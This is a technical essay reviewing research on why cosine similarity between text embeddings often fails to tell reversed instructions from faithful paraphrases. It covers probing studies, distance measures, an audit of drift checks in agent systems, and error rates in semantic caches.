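cos(reference, paraphrase) = t² + 0 + p² = 1 − r²

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the reversal scores 0.92 and the paraphrase 0.84. The reversal scores higher whenever 2p² is less than r². If r stays at 0.4, the paraphrase scores higher only when p, the polarity part, is above about 0.28.

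The result also depends on how much of the original's wording the paraphrase keeps. If the paraphrase's wording part keeps a share s of the original's contribution, its cosine with the original is 1 − (1 − s)r². With the numbers above, the paraphrase and the reversal score the same at s = 0.5. The same encoder could therefore pass a test with close paraphrases but fail one with loose paraphrases. This fits the results of Mahajan and colleagues, in which negations usually scored below synonym edits but above full paraphrases.

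The cosine of real embeddings is always a sum of this kind, even though they don't come in three labelled parts. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) transforms embeddings with independent component analysis, a statistical method that finds axes which vary as independently as possible. Many of these axes are easier to interpret than the original dimensions. The paper interprets each term of the cosine as the meaning that two embeddings share along one axis. If polarity has its own axis, it contributes one term among hundreds.

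Some encoders also raise all scores. Vectors from plain language models tend to cluster in a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated sentences look similar, as Parupudi (2026) explains in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. In the toy model, suppose that a component common to all texts makes up 80% of each vector's squared length. Every cosine c then becomes 0.8 + 0.2c. The reversal rises from 0.92 to 0.984, the paraphrase from 0.84 to 0.968, and an unrelated text from 0 to 0.8. The order stays the same, but a reversal score of 0.98 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts score.

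### Can cosine be arbitrary?

The weight that cosine gives to polarity can even be an arbitrary result of training. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple film-recommendation models. Such a model has a vector for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. If we triple one coordinate in every film vector and divide the same coordinate by three in every user vector, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between films change.

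Two film vectors at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of each raises the cosine to 0.8, while tripling the second lowers it to −0.8. If the first coordinate stood for topic and the second for polarity, the same model could give two opposites a very high or very low similarity score, depending on which coordinate was tripled.

Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models with one common training objective. With another common objective, the cosines are unique, though not necessarily the best measure of similarity. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but offer no proof.

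*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that vectors can no longer be rescaled freely if training keeps each one at length 1, as contrastive training usually does. The proof has a gap, because some small sets of vectors can still be rescaled. If the only two vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. No such rescaling would keep thousands of text vectors with varied directions at length 1, so the conclusion holds for ordinary sentence encoders.

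Steck's warning still applies when someone uses cosine to compare vectors from a plain language model, which wasn't trained to compare them that way. Bouhsine concedes this but also claims that the cosines of sentence-transformers "reflect genuine semantic relationships", which doesn't follow from the proof. Training with vectors of length 1 makes the angles well defined, but their meaning still depends on which texts the trainers paired.

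### What the geometry rules out

Even ideal training could not make cosine express every logical relation between texts, because closeness in cosine is roughly transitive. The angle between two unit vectors is the shortest distance between them along the surface of a sphere, so angles obey the triangle inequality: the angle from A to C is at most the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. If A and B have a cosine of 0.95 (an angle of 18.2°), and so do B and C, then A and C are at most 36.4° apart and have a cosine of at least 0.805.

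A sentence and its paraphrase can both contradict a third sentence without contradicting each other, as Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *SPARSECL*. But two sentences that are both very close to a third must also be fairly close to each other. Closeness therefore cannot represent contradiction, even though contradictory sentences often lie close together.

The triangle inequality also limits how far apart an encoder can place the first and last sentences in a series if it places each one close to the next. For example, the "must" in "Staff must log each dose" could change to "should", then "may", then "need not". If each version is within 10° of the one before (a cosine of 0.985), the last is at most 30° from the first and scores at least 0.866, even though it removes the duty. To place them more than 30° apart, the encoder has to separate at least one version from the next by more than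 10°.

It might seem natural to give contradictory claims a cosine of −1, but this works only for pairs. For n unit vectors, the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. That squared length is n plus the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so if the largest of these cosines is m,

0 ≤ n + n(n − 1)m, and therefore m ≥ −1/(n − 1).

Any set of n vectors includes at least one pair with a cosine of −1/(n − 1) or more, which is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. Suppose eleven claims each give a different number of minutes for a tank to empty. Every pair of claims is contradictory, but at least one pair must have a cosine of −0.1 or more, so a rule such as "contradiction means −1" can't hold. A check with a threshold of 0.9 could still work, because all eleven claims could be almost at right angles and score close to 0.

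Unrelated texts score close to 0, so if opposite sentences did too, the score couldn't distinguish them. A single score can't show both that two texts are about the same thing and that they disagree. A related sentence such as "The tank was cleaned on Monday" could get the same score against "The tank is empty" as "The tank is not empty" does. Marelli and colleagues avoided this problem in the SICK dataset by collecting a relatedness rating and a separate entailment label for each pair.

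Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, go further and prove an impossibility result. They studied models like CLIP, which places images and captions in one space and compares them by cosine. They show that no such space can represent basic image content correctly and also meet their three conditions for negation:

- A text and its negation are less similar than the negation and any other text.
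- An image is less similar to a text that denies its content than to any other text.
- Two different negated texts are more similar to each other than the same two texts without negation.

The conditions rule out the simplest design, which would give each text's negation the opposite vector. This design would meet the condition about a text and its negation, but not the condition that two negated texts be more similar than their originals. Negating both vectors leaves their cosine unchanged, since (−u) · (−v) = u · v.

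These conditions are stricter than a check for reversed reasoning requires. The condition on negation requires "no apple" to be closer to "car" than to "apple". A check only needs the negation to score below every acceptable paraphrase, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The best NLI-trained encoders on *SemAntoNeg* often rank simple sentences this way.

### Is the reversal missing from the vector or just unread?

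Probing classifiers can help explain why opposite sentences score so high. Researchers freeze an encoder, collect its vectors for many sentences, and train a small classifier to predict a property of each sentence from its vector alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vectors must encode that property in some form, whether or not cosine similarity reflects it.

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, applied this method to negation and semantic roles. Each sentence in the negation test had two verbs and one negation, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The classifier received the sentence vector and one of the verbs, and had to decide whether the negation applied to that verb. Since every sentence contained a negation, detecting "not" didn't help. Adverbs often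 separated the negation from its verb, and the test sentences used adverbs that the classifier had not seen in training. In the role test, the classifier had to decide whether a given noun performed the action of a given verb. For each test, it trained on 4,000 examples and was tested on 1,000 new ones.

| Encoder | Negation | Semantic role |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 50.9% | 51.3% |
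| Denoising autoencoder | 99.0% | 63.7% |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 96.6% | 62.3% |
| Skip-Thought, reading in both directions | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| InferSent, trained on NLI | 97.2% | 50.1% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Averaged word vectors did no better, as expected, because averaging discards word order. The classifier also performed at chance when Ettinger and colleagues replaced the sentence vectors with random ones. Three encoders therefore succeeded on negation because of what their vectors contain.

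The result doesn't show that these encoders understood negation, because they may simply have linked "not" to the next verb, as Ettinger and colleagues suspect. That would explain why Skip-Thought did worse when it read in both directions, since half of its vector then comes from reading backwards, where the verb comes before the "not". The test also used only 14 nouns and verbs as probes. These encoders predate the ones in use today, so the exact percentages are of historical interest.

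A small classifier could almost always identify from InferSent's vectors which verb was negated, but not who did what to whom. An encoder like this may give "The leak caused the fire" and "The fire caused the leak" similar vectors because it loses the difference between them, or because it stores the difference in a form too complicated for a small classifier to find. If the difference is lost, re-weighting the vectors' dimensions won't help.

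More recently, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied negation in CLIP's text encoder in *Similarity Is Not Logic*. For many kinds of object, they subtracted the object's vector from the vector for its negation. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, so the encoder has something like a general direction for "not". When they ranked images by this direction alone, the ranking favoured images without the object 70% of the time.

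Yet this signal had almost no effect on the search results. The queries "a X" and "no X" ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", an image without the object outscored an image with it only about 12% of the time, so the query mostly retrieved images of X.

To find out why, Alshehri and colleagues split each query vector into a part that could be built from the vectors of the objects named in the query and a remainder that carried the effect of words such as "no" and "and". They then multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors. For "no X", the share of correct rankings rose from 12% to about 66%, which suggests that the signal had been present but too weak. For "neither A nor B", rankings based on the remainder alone were correct only 17% of the time, far below chance, and amplifying the remainder left the rankings inverted.

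In the toy model, doubling the polarity part and rescaling the vectors to length 1 lowers the reversal's score from 0.92 to 0.71 and raises the paraphrase's from 0.84 to 0.86. This works because the model assumes one polarity direction for all texts. In CLIP, the directions agree only partly, so one correction would not work equally well for every text. The CLIP percentages also may not apply to checks on model outputs, because those checks compare two texts, while CLIP's vectors are used to match captions with images. Still, Cao's results with text encoders also suggest that embeddings hold some information about negation, since giving some dimensions of finished embeddings more weight improved their handling of negation without retraining the encoder.

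### Does another distance measure help?

If the vectors contain the information, a better way of comparing them might reveal it. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) tested 18 measures on text and program code. They found that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improved results by 24 to 66% for CodeBERT, an encoder for code.

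Their code pairs suit the question well. They made one set with harmless edits to working programs, such as renaming variables, and another with edits that changed what the program does, such as turning "+" into "−" or ">" into "≤". They ran tests to confirm that the harmless edits preserved the program's behaviour and that the others changed it. The table shows average similarity scores, which should be high for harmless edits and translations and low in the other two columns.

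| Encoder and measure | Harmless edit | Same task in another language | Changed behaviour | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, cosine | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
| CodeBERT, Euclidean | 0.688 | 0.595 | 0.758 | 0.331 |
| GraphCodeBERT, cosine | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.982 | 0.765 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Euclidean | 0.531 | 0.458 | 0.615 | 0.212 |

Scores fell by 24% for programs with changed behaviour (from 0.999 to 0.758) and by 66% for different tasks (from 0.966 to 0.331). But they also fell by 31% for harmless edits and by 40% for translations into another language. The four categories rank in the same order under both measures, and programs with changed behaviour still score higher on average than harmless edits. The reported gain is a change of scale, which would disappear if the threshold were adjusted.

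On unit vectors, the order could not have changed. If u and v have length 1, the squared distance between them is

‖u − v‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(u · v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so the pair with the higher cosine always has the smaller distance, as Bouhsine points out. For other vectors, distance also depends on length. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.999 are 0.045 apart if their length is 1 and 0.45 apart if it is 10. A common way to turn a distance d into a similarity is 1/(1 + d), which gives 0.96 in the one case and 0.69 in the other. Longer vectors alone can therefore produce a drop as large as the one in the table.

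For text encoders, Nikiema and colleagues describe the effect of Euclidean distance as a negligible improvement of 0 to 3%, but the average scores for opposite and scrambled sentences rose by 0.01 to 0.03, which is slightly worse. This rise may be noise, because their dot-product scores also differ from their cosine scores by up to 0.03, even though they describe the embeddings as normalised, which should make the two equal. They recommend a version of Jaccard similarity for text because it scored opposites 20 to 25% lower than cosine did, but they don't compare this with its effect on synonyms.

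The most striking figure reported, a false positive rate of 99.9% for CodeBERT, matches its average cosine of 0.999 for programs with changed behaviour, but an average score is not an error rate. AUROC would have avoided both problems because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

Parupudi's larger comparison, which covered 19 measures and 19 encoders on seven datasets, found that some measures beat cosine, but by very little unless the encoder's vectors were crowded together. The best alternative raised the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001 on average for the ten encoders with well-spread vectors, and by 0.055 for the nine crowded ones. The most successful measure on the crowded encoders compares the rank order of the numbers in each vector, so a few very large numbers cannot dominate the result. The gain may not extend to telling a denial from a paraphrase,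 because none of the seven datasets isolates reversals, and for the two NLI datasets Parupudi gave contradictory and neutral pairs the same label.

Nikiema and colleagues found a much larger difference when they asked language models to rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. These are average scores, and "rewritten" means a much more complex program that does the same thing.

| Measure | Synonym | Negation | Antonym | Code, harmless edit | Code, rewritten | Code, changed behaviour |
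|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – | – |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both separated synonyms from opposites by a wide margin, which none of the embedding measures did. On code, they distinguished harmless edits from harmful ones but had trouble with rewritten programs. GPT-4o gave a rewritten program and one with changed behaviour almost the same score, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the changed one higher. Nikiema and colleagues call the middling scores for changed behaviour "appropriate uncertainty", even though their tests had already confirmed that those programs behaved differently. Both models date from 2024, so their scores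 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

They also compared prompts and concluded that simple ones were best at detecting differences, because these gave the lowest scores to pairs that differed in meaning. This again ignores the scores for pairs with the same meaning. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step, its average score rose from about 0.30 to 0.39 for negations and antonyms, but from 0.79 to 0.97 for synonyms, so the gap between them widened. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same change narrowed the gap from 0.57 to 0.46.

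## Does the score still track meaning when wording is held constant?

When a reversal and a paraphrase share equally many words with the original, the better encoders usually score the paraphrase higher, while others do no better than chance. In ordinary writing, however, a reversal usually shares far more words with the original than a full restatement does, and a fixed cutoff on cosine similarity then fails even with a good encoder. Most of this evidence comes from one small study, Frias's August 2026 audit of similarity checks in software agents.

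### How wording can decide a test

People usually reverse an instruction by adding or changing a word or two, but when they restate it in full, they replace most of the words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had an average token Jaccard of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. In a test set written this way, the two groups differ in wording as well as meaning, so a metric that responded only to wording would score every reversal as more similar to the original than every restatement.

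Frias compared ten close reversals with ten distant restatements for each of two tasks, using nine configurations of seven encoders. The reversals almost always scored higher. The AUROC, here the chance that a restatement scores above a reversal, was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of task and configuration, meaning that the reversal scored higher in all 100 possible pairings. It was at most 0.040 in the other five.

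Chance is an unlikely explanation for the perfect separation between reversals and restatements, even with so few texts. Each reversal shares its original with a restatement, so the 20 scores aren't independent, and a fair test swaps the labels only within each of the ten pairs. Of the 1,024 possible labelings, only two separate the scores perfectly, one in each direction, which gives a probability of about 0.002.

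An encoder with an AUROC of 0 may still respond to reversals, only less than it does to new wording. To find out, a tester has to vary meaning and wording separately.

### Crossing meaning with wording

Frias varied meaning and wording separately in a 2 × 2 design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its meaning and share either many or few words with it. The table below illustrates this with an invented original, "Close the valve before the tank is full." The last column gives scores from an imaginary encoder, calculated as 0.5 plus 0.4 times the word overlap, plus another 0.05 if the meaning is the same.

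| Meaning | Overlap | Variant | Token Jaccard | Imaginary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | Shut the valve before the tank is full. | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Opposite | High | Open the valve before the tank is full. | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Same | Low | Stop the inflow while some room remains. | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Opposite | Low | Keep the inflow running until no room remains. | 0.07 | 0.53 |

A naturally written test would compare only the second and third rows. The reversal scores 0.80 and the restatement 0.58, so the encoder appears to do worse than chance. If we compare texts only at the same level of overlap, the faithful version scores higher both times (0.85 against 0.80, and 0.58 against 0.53). An AUROC calculated this way is called stratified. The stratified AUROC is 1 here, while the natural test gives an AUROC of 0.

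The test set had 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses are the same, and telling whether a constraint survives a rewrite. A language model generated the texts, and Frias matched their overlap without running any encoder, so the scores could not influence the choice of pairs. An earlier handwritten set had failed its check because, within one level of overlap, the two kinds of meaning still differed in average token Jaccard (0.721 against 0.520).

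On the balanced set, the stratified AUROC for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the nine configurations and two tasks, with a median of 0.740 for hypotheses and 0.728 for constraints. So the typical configuration did respond to reversed meaning, and the near-zero results came from the composition of the natural test set.

The same pairs also show how strongly the score responds to wording. Frias compared high-overlap with low-overlap texts of the same meaning, and all nine configurations separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. That contrast is extreme because the two levels differ by more than 0.6 in token Jaccard. When the difference was only about 0.08 to 0.16, the median AUROC was 0.72 for one task and 0.74 for the other. A typical encoder therefore detected a small difference in shared words about as well as a complete reversal of meaning.

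Psychologists call this kind of test discriminant validity. A measure has to respond to what it is supposed to measure and not to something else that tends to accompany it. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to studies that use embeddings to measure social concepts such as novelty or bias. The title refers to the presumption that a distance between embeddings directly measures such a concept. They split each embedding into one part for the concept and another for everything else, such as topic and style. As in the earlier toy model, the cosine reveals little about the concept if the second part is much longer than the first. In Frias's setting, the concept is the decision that a text expresses, and the wording belongs to the second part. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers and found that eleven had shown discriminant validity only in part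 and six not at all.

Their worked example shows how hard it is to separate the two parts after the fact. They built a score for gratitude in online comments and found that "topic" alone explained 78% of its variation (R² = 0.776), which they read as a warning sign. But they derived their topic variables from the words in each comment, and people mostly express gratitude with a few words, such as "thanks". Together with measures of length and style, the topic variables predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUC of 0.966. Length and style alone explained only about 2% of the variation in the score, so the topic variables probably contained much of the concept they were supposed to exclude. Writing texts for all four combinations of wording and meaning avoids this problem because the two then vary independently.

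### Can embeddings represent negation after all?

For a check, the most important comparison is between a reversal and a paraphrase that each share about 72% of their words with the original. On the hypotheses, a BGE encoder reached an AUROC of 0.900, an mxbai encoder 0.895, the two E5 configurations 0.85 to 0.87, and a GTE encoder 0.815. On the constraints, the BGE and mxbai encoders scored lower, at 0.790 and 0.820 respectively.

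These results contradict the claim that embeddings cannot represent negation, at least if it is meant to cover all encoders. Frias suggests that the claim may have arisen from naturally written test sets, such as the biomedical pairs of Blagec and colleagues, in which negated sentences kept most of the original wording and sentences with similar meanings did not. This is plausible for tests of that kind but doesn't explain all the earlier failures. The edits in *HEROS* were almost equally small, yet many encoders without NLI training still placed a denial closer to the original than a sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. Some of Frias's configurations also stayed at chance when wording was held constant. So only some encoders represent reversals well enough to rank them below paraphrases.

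The confound misled Frias too. In an early result that was going to be a headline finding, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Language model agents then reviewed the study's main claims under scoring rules fixed in advance, and pointed out that the reversals had high overlap in wording with the original while the restatements had low overlap. When overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding more than same-meaning texts in 29 of 36 comparisons.

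The exact figures deserve little weight. Each cell has only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for BGE's 0.900 is 0.73 to 1.00. Only 8 of the 18 matched contrasts were distinguishable from chance. One person did the whole study, and one annotator labelled the texts, which are all short instructions like those used in software and clinical work. No human had independently repeated the study when it appeared. The broad pattern is much more reliable than the ranking of encoders, because the confound produced the same inversion in every configuration.

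The closest independent test is Deng's *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), which appeared a month later. It uses a different kind of reversal, so it isn't a replication. The sentence pairs in its main test set share almost all their words, and those that differ in meaning do so mostly through word order, as in "The leak caused the fire" and "The fire caused the leak". Deng matched the word overlap of the paraphrases and non-paraphrases and scored 900 English pairs with 19 encoders. Most reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. E5-Mistral-7B, which is far larger than most of the others, scored 0.613.

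These scores are well below Frias's 0.79 to 0.90 and come from a much larger sample. The kind of edit probably explains much of the gap. Role swaps were also harder than negation in earlier tests, and Ettinger and colleagues could hardly recover semantic roles from sentence vectors that clearly encoded which verb was negated. Deng's other results fit this explanation. Three ordinary encoders scored 0.81 to 0.83 on pairs of Quora questions, again with matched overlap. Those questions often differ slightly in subject as well, which makes them easier to tell apart.

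Deng concludes that the embeddings used by search systems don't encode whether two sentences mean the same thing, and that a model has to read both sentences together to work this out. The results on scrambled sentences support this, but the Quora results support only a narrower conclusion. When wording is held constant, the score carries a usable signal for some changes in meaning but almost none for changes in word order.

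Newer and larger encoders show a similar divide. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models an original text, a paraphrase and a distractor that kept most of the original's words but changed its meaning. A model succeeded if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The embedding models Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM were almost perfect when the distractor only named a different entity, but struggled when it changed an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The test does not hold word overlap constant, so part of the difficulty comes from the paraphrase's new wording. But the distractor's wording is also closer to the original in the entity test, so wording alone can't explain why the models did worse on attributes and relations.

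### A deployed check that flagged nothing

Frias also tested a check, taken from a working agent system, that is supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The check uses nomic-embed-text-v1.5, an encoder whose vectors can be shortened, and keeps only 256 numbers per text. It defines drift as 1 minus the cosine between the two vectors and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, or when the cosine is below 0.60.

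The cosine similarity check caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the edit changed "Withhold" to "Administer". The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9608, so the check passed an instruction to give the drug to patients who should not get it.

The small sample matters less here than elsewhere in the study. All 56 edits scored at least 0.832, far above the cutoff of 0.60, so a few more edits of the same kind would hardly have changed the outcome. The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even with the cutoff tuned on the test texts themselves, balanced accuracy never rose above 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of acceptable texts a check passes and the share of altered texts it flags, and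 guessing gives 0.5.

The edits came from two collections. The first was written within the project and has 26 altered instructions and 5 faithful rewrites. The second was written by a separate session that had not seen the project's texts or code, and has 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful rewrites. For each kind of edit, the table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores above an altered instruction.

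| Kind of edit | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Performance was close to chance on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. It was far below chance on weakened obligations and changed quantities, where the altered instruction usually scored higher than a genuine rewrite. One likely reason is that "must" and "should" appear in almost the same contexts, as do two different numbers, so swapping them barely changes the vector. Each figure comes from only a handful of edits, but the types of edit ranked similarly in both collections. These results are also some of the only direct evidence on changed quantities, which the earlier sentence tests largely left out.

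Even with its full-length vectors and the recommended prefix, the encoder did no better than chance in the balanced 2 × 2 test, so the shortened vectors do not fully explain the result. It scored 0.490 on hypotheses and 0.550 on constraints in that setup, compared with 0.535 and 0.440 with the shortened vectors.

### Why no single cutoff works

Even if an encoder ranks reversals below paraphrases at equal overlap, a single cutoff may not separate them when overlap varies. The imaginary encoder in the valve example ranks every pair correctly at equal overlap, but the cutoff has to lie between 0.80 and 0.85 for the high-overlap texts and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the low-overlap texts. A cutoff of 0.82 flags both reversals but also the faithful low-overlap restatement, while a cutoff of 0.55 passes both faithful texts but also the high-overlap reversal. The balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both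 cases.

With the real encoders, the best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264). Using one cutoff for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15, compared with using the best cutoff for each.

Developers rarely choose even the best single cutoff for their texts. Frias searched public code by keyword, found 36 places that might contain a similarity check, and read 11 of them. Nine were real checks with a fixed cutoff, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. This is too haphazard a sample to show how common such checks are, but it does show how little agreement there is on the right value. Frias then tested five cutoffs in use:

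| Cosine cutoff | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | Code that decides what an agent stores in its memory |
| 0.80 | Framework defaults, including LlamaIndex's check for correct answers |
| 0.85 | A vendor's advice on when a text has drifted too far |
| 0.95 | A LangChain filter that removes redundant documents |

Across the 90 combinations of nine configurations, five cutoffs and two tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. The typical combination was therefore barely better than chance, and the best one still had an average error rate of 30% across the two kinds of text.

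At its default setting, LlamaIndex's check accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's texts, depending on the encoder. It accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In 20% to 90% of the cases where two documents disagreed, LangChain's filter discarded one as redundant. These rates apply to texts written to contain reversals, and a product that rarely receives reversals would make fewer of these errors. The developers would probably not have noticed the problem either way, because none of the four test suites Frias examined contained a pair of texts with shared wording and opposite decisions.

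Avoiding a fixed cutoff did not solve the problem. Frias tested a tool that splits documents into chunks using a cutoff adapted to the text, and it detected none of 20 reversals with any encoder. A method that searches for the closest paraphrases returned the wrong partner 20% to 40% of the time.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tested two repairs that a developer might try first, and wrote down the predictions and pass marks in advance. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the balanced test. The second kept cosine similarity and used logistic regression to combine it with token Jaccard. Frias fitted both on the balanced set, then applied them unchanged to the two collections of altered instructions. The comparison also includes an earlier result for an NLI model.

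| Repair | Measure | Project's own collection | Separately written collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The better encoder failed on both collections, as Frias had predicted. It performs well when word overlap is equal, but that didn't help because the texts in these collections weren't matched for overlap.

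Combining cosine with overlap looked much more promising. Frias had predicted that it would reach the pass mark of 0.70 on the separately written texts, but it reached only 0.533. In the project's own collection, the faithful rewrites had a token Jaccard of 0.11 to 0.50, while the altered instructions averaged about 0.65, so overlap helped tell them apart. In the other collection, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and overlap no longer helped. A correction for wording depends on how the writers of the test texts rephrase things, which varies from writer to writer.

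The drop from 0.750 to 0.533 may overstate the change, because the first figure is based on very few texts. The repair flagged 13 of the 26 altered instructions and passed all 5 faithful rewrites, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.750. If it had flagged one of the faithful rewrites, the figure would have been 0.65. So the score on the project's own texts was not strong evidence that the repair worked.

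The same caution applies to the NLI model. Its AUROC of 0.533 on the separately written texts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71, so the check could be useless or moderately useful. Frias tested only one such model and doesn't conclude that the checks can't be fixed. But the study shows that a good result on a developer's own examples can disappear when someone else writes the texts.

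One pipeline in the audit tried a geometric repair. It projected finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space that some models use to represent hierarchies, and ranked texts by their distance there. For two embeddings u and v of length 1 and a curvature setting c, that distance is

d = (1/√c) arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√c) ‖u − v‖²).

The only part of the formula that depends on the texts is ‖u − v‖², the squared straight-line distance, which for unit vectors rises as the cosine falls. Projecting ordinary unit vectors into hyperbolic space after encoding therefore leaves the ranking the same for any value of c. Hyperbolic space can still help when an encoder learns its vectors there.

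### Error rates in semantic caches

Semantic caches offer a second test of fixed cutoffs, with far more data. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one, which avoids running the model again. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which are very similar but need different answers. They replayed 60,000 chat requests and 150,000 search queries through a cache with different cutoffs. The table shows the share of all requests for which the cache reused an answer, and the share for which it reused an answer that was wrong according to the benchmark's labels.

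| Cutoff | Chat: reused | Chat: wrong | Search: reused | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the cutoff reduces the number of errors, but mostly because the cache answers fewer requests. On the chat data, 7.1% of the reused answers were wrong at a cutoff of 0.97, and 7.4% at 0.99. On the search data, the share fell from 40% at 0.80 to 17% at 0.97 and 13% at 0.99. The same cutoff gives very different results on the two datasets, so a value tuned on one would not suit the other.

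These error rates are overstated, however, because many of the labels are wrong. The benchmarks count a reused answer as correct only if both questions are in the same group, but they sometimes separate questions that differ only in word order or a plural. Xin and Abouelseoud had an annotator check a sample without seeing the labels. They estimate that 81% to 88% of the supposed errors above 0.97 were answers the cache could safely reuse. With this correction, the chat error rate at 0.97 falls from 5.2% to 0.95%.

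The correction is smaller at lower cutoffs. At 0.80 on the chat data, correcting only the matches above 0.97 lowers the error rate from 11.4% to about 7%. For the search data, the annotator judged that 40% of the supposed errors between 0.80 and 0.97 were acceptable and that 12% of the supposedly correct answers were not. That would reduce the error rate from 34.3% to roughly a fifth of all requests. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one annotator and 25 pairs of each kind. The first author also sells a service that checks cached answers, and so benefits if the problem looks serious, although the label check lowered the study's own error rates.

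The errors include every kind of wrong match, and the study doesn't count how many are reversals. Some clearly are, such as "convert audio to video" matched with "convert video to audio". The results are therefore better evidence about fixed cutoffs than about reversed reasoning.

Other studies of caches found the same difficulty with cutoffs. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work on vCache, a cache that learns a separate cutoff for each stored question. That work found that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily and that the best cutoff varies widely between stored questions. When Xin and Abouelseoud tested vCache's method, it kept the error rate below 1% on every dataset. But the cache reused an answer for fewer than 4% of requests, because it needs several observations of each stored question before it can set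 a cutoff.

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) compared nine encoders on 74,265 pairs of queries and candidate matches. Each encoder's score was the cache's precision averaged over every share of queries it could answer. Only 45% of the queries had a true match, so even a perfect cache would make errors once it answered more than 45% of them, and it would score 0.45 + 0.45 × ln(1/0.45), or about 0.81. The nine encoders scored between 0.35 and 0.45.

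Much of this shortfall seems to arise because scores from different queries aren't comparable, so 0.9 may indicate a true match for one query and a false one for another. Baral and colleagues' most effective remedy fits this explanation, since it rescales each query's scores against those of the other candidates for the same query. They instead attribute much of the shortfall to scores that lie in the wrong place for a fixed cutoff. That can't be quite right, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores and wouldn't change if all of them were shifted or stretched. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test, which counts a match as wrong if the cache picks a stored question other than the labelled one, even if the one it picked would do equally well.

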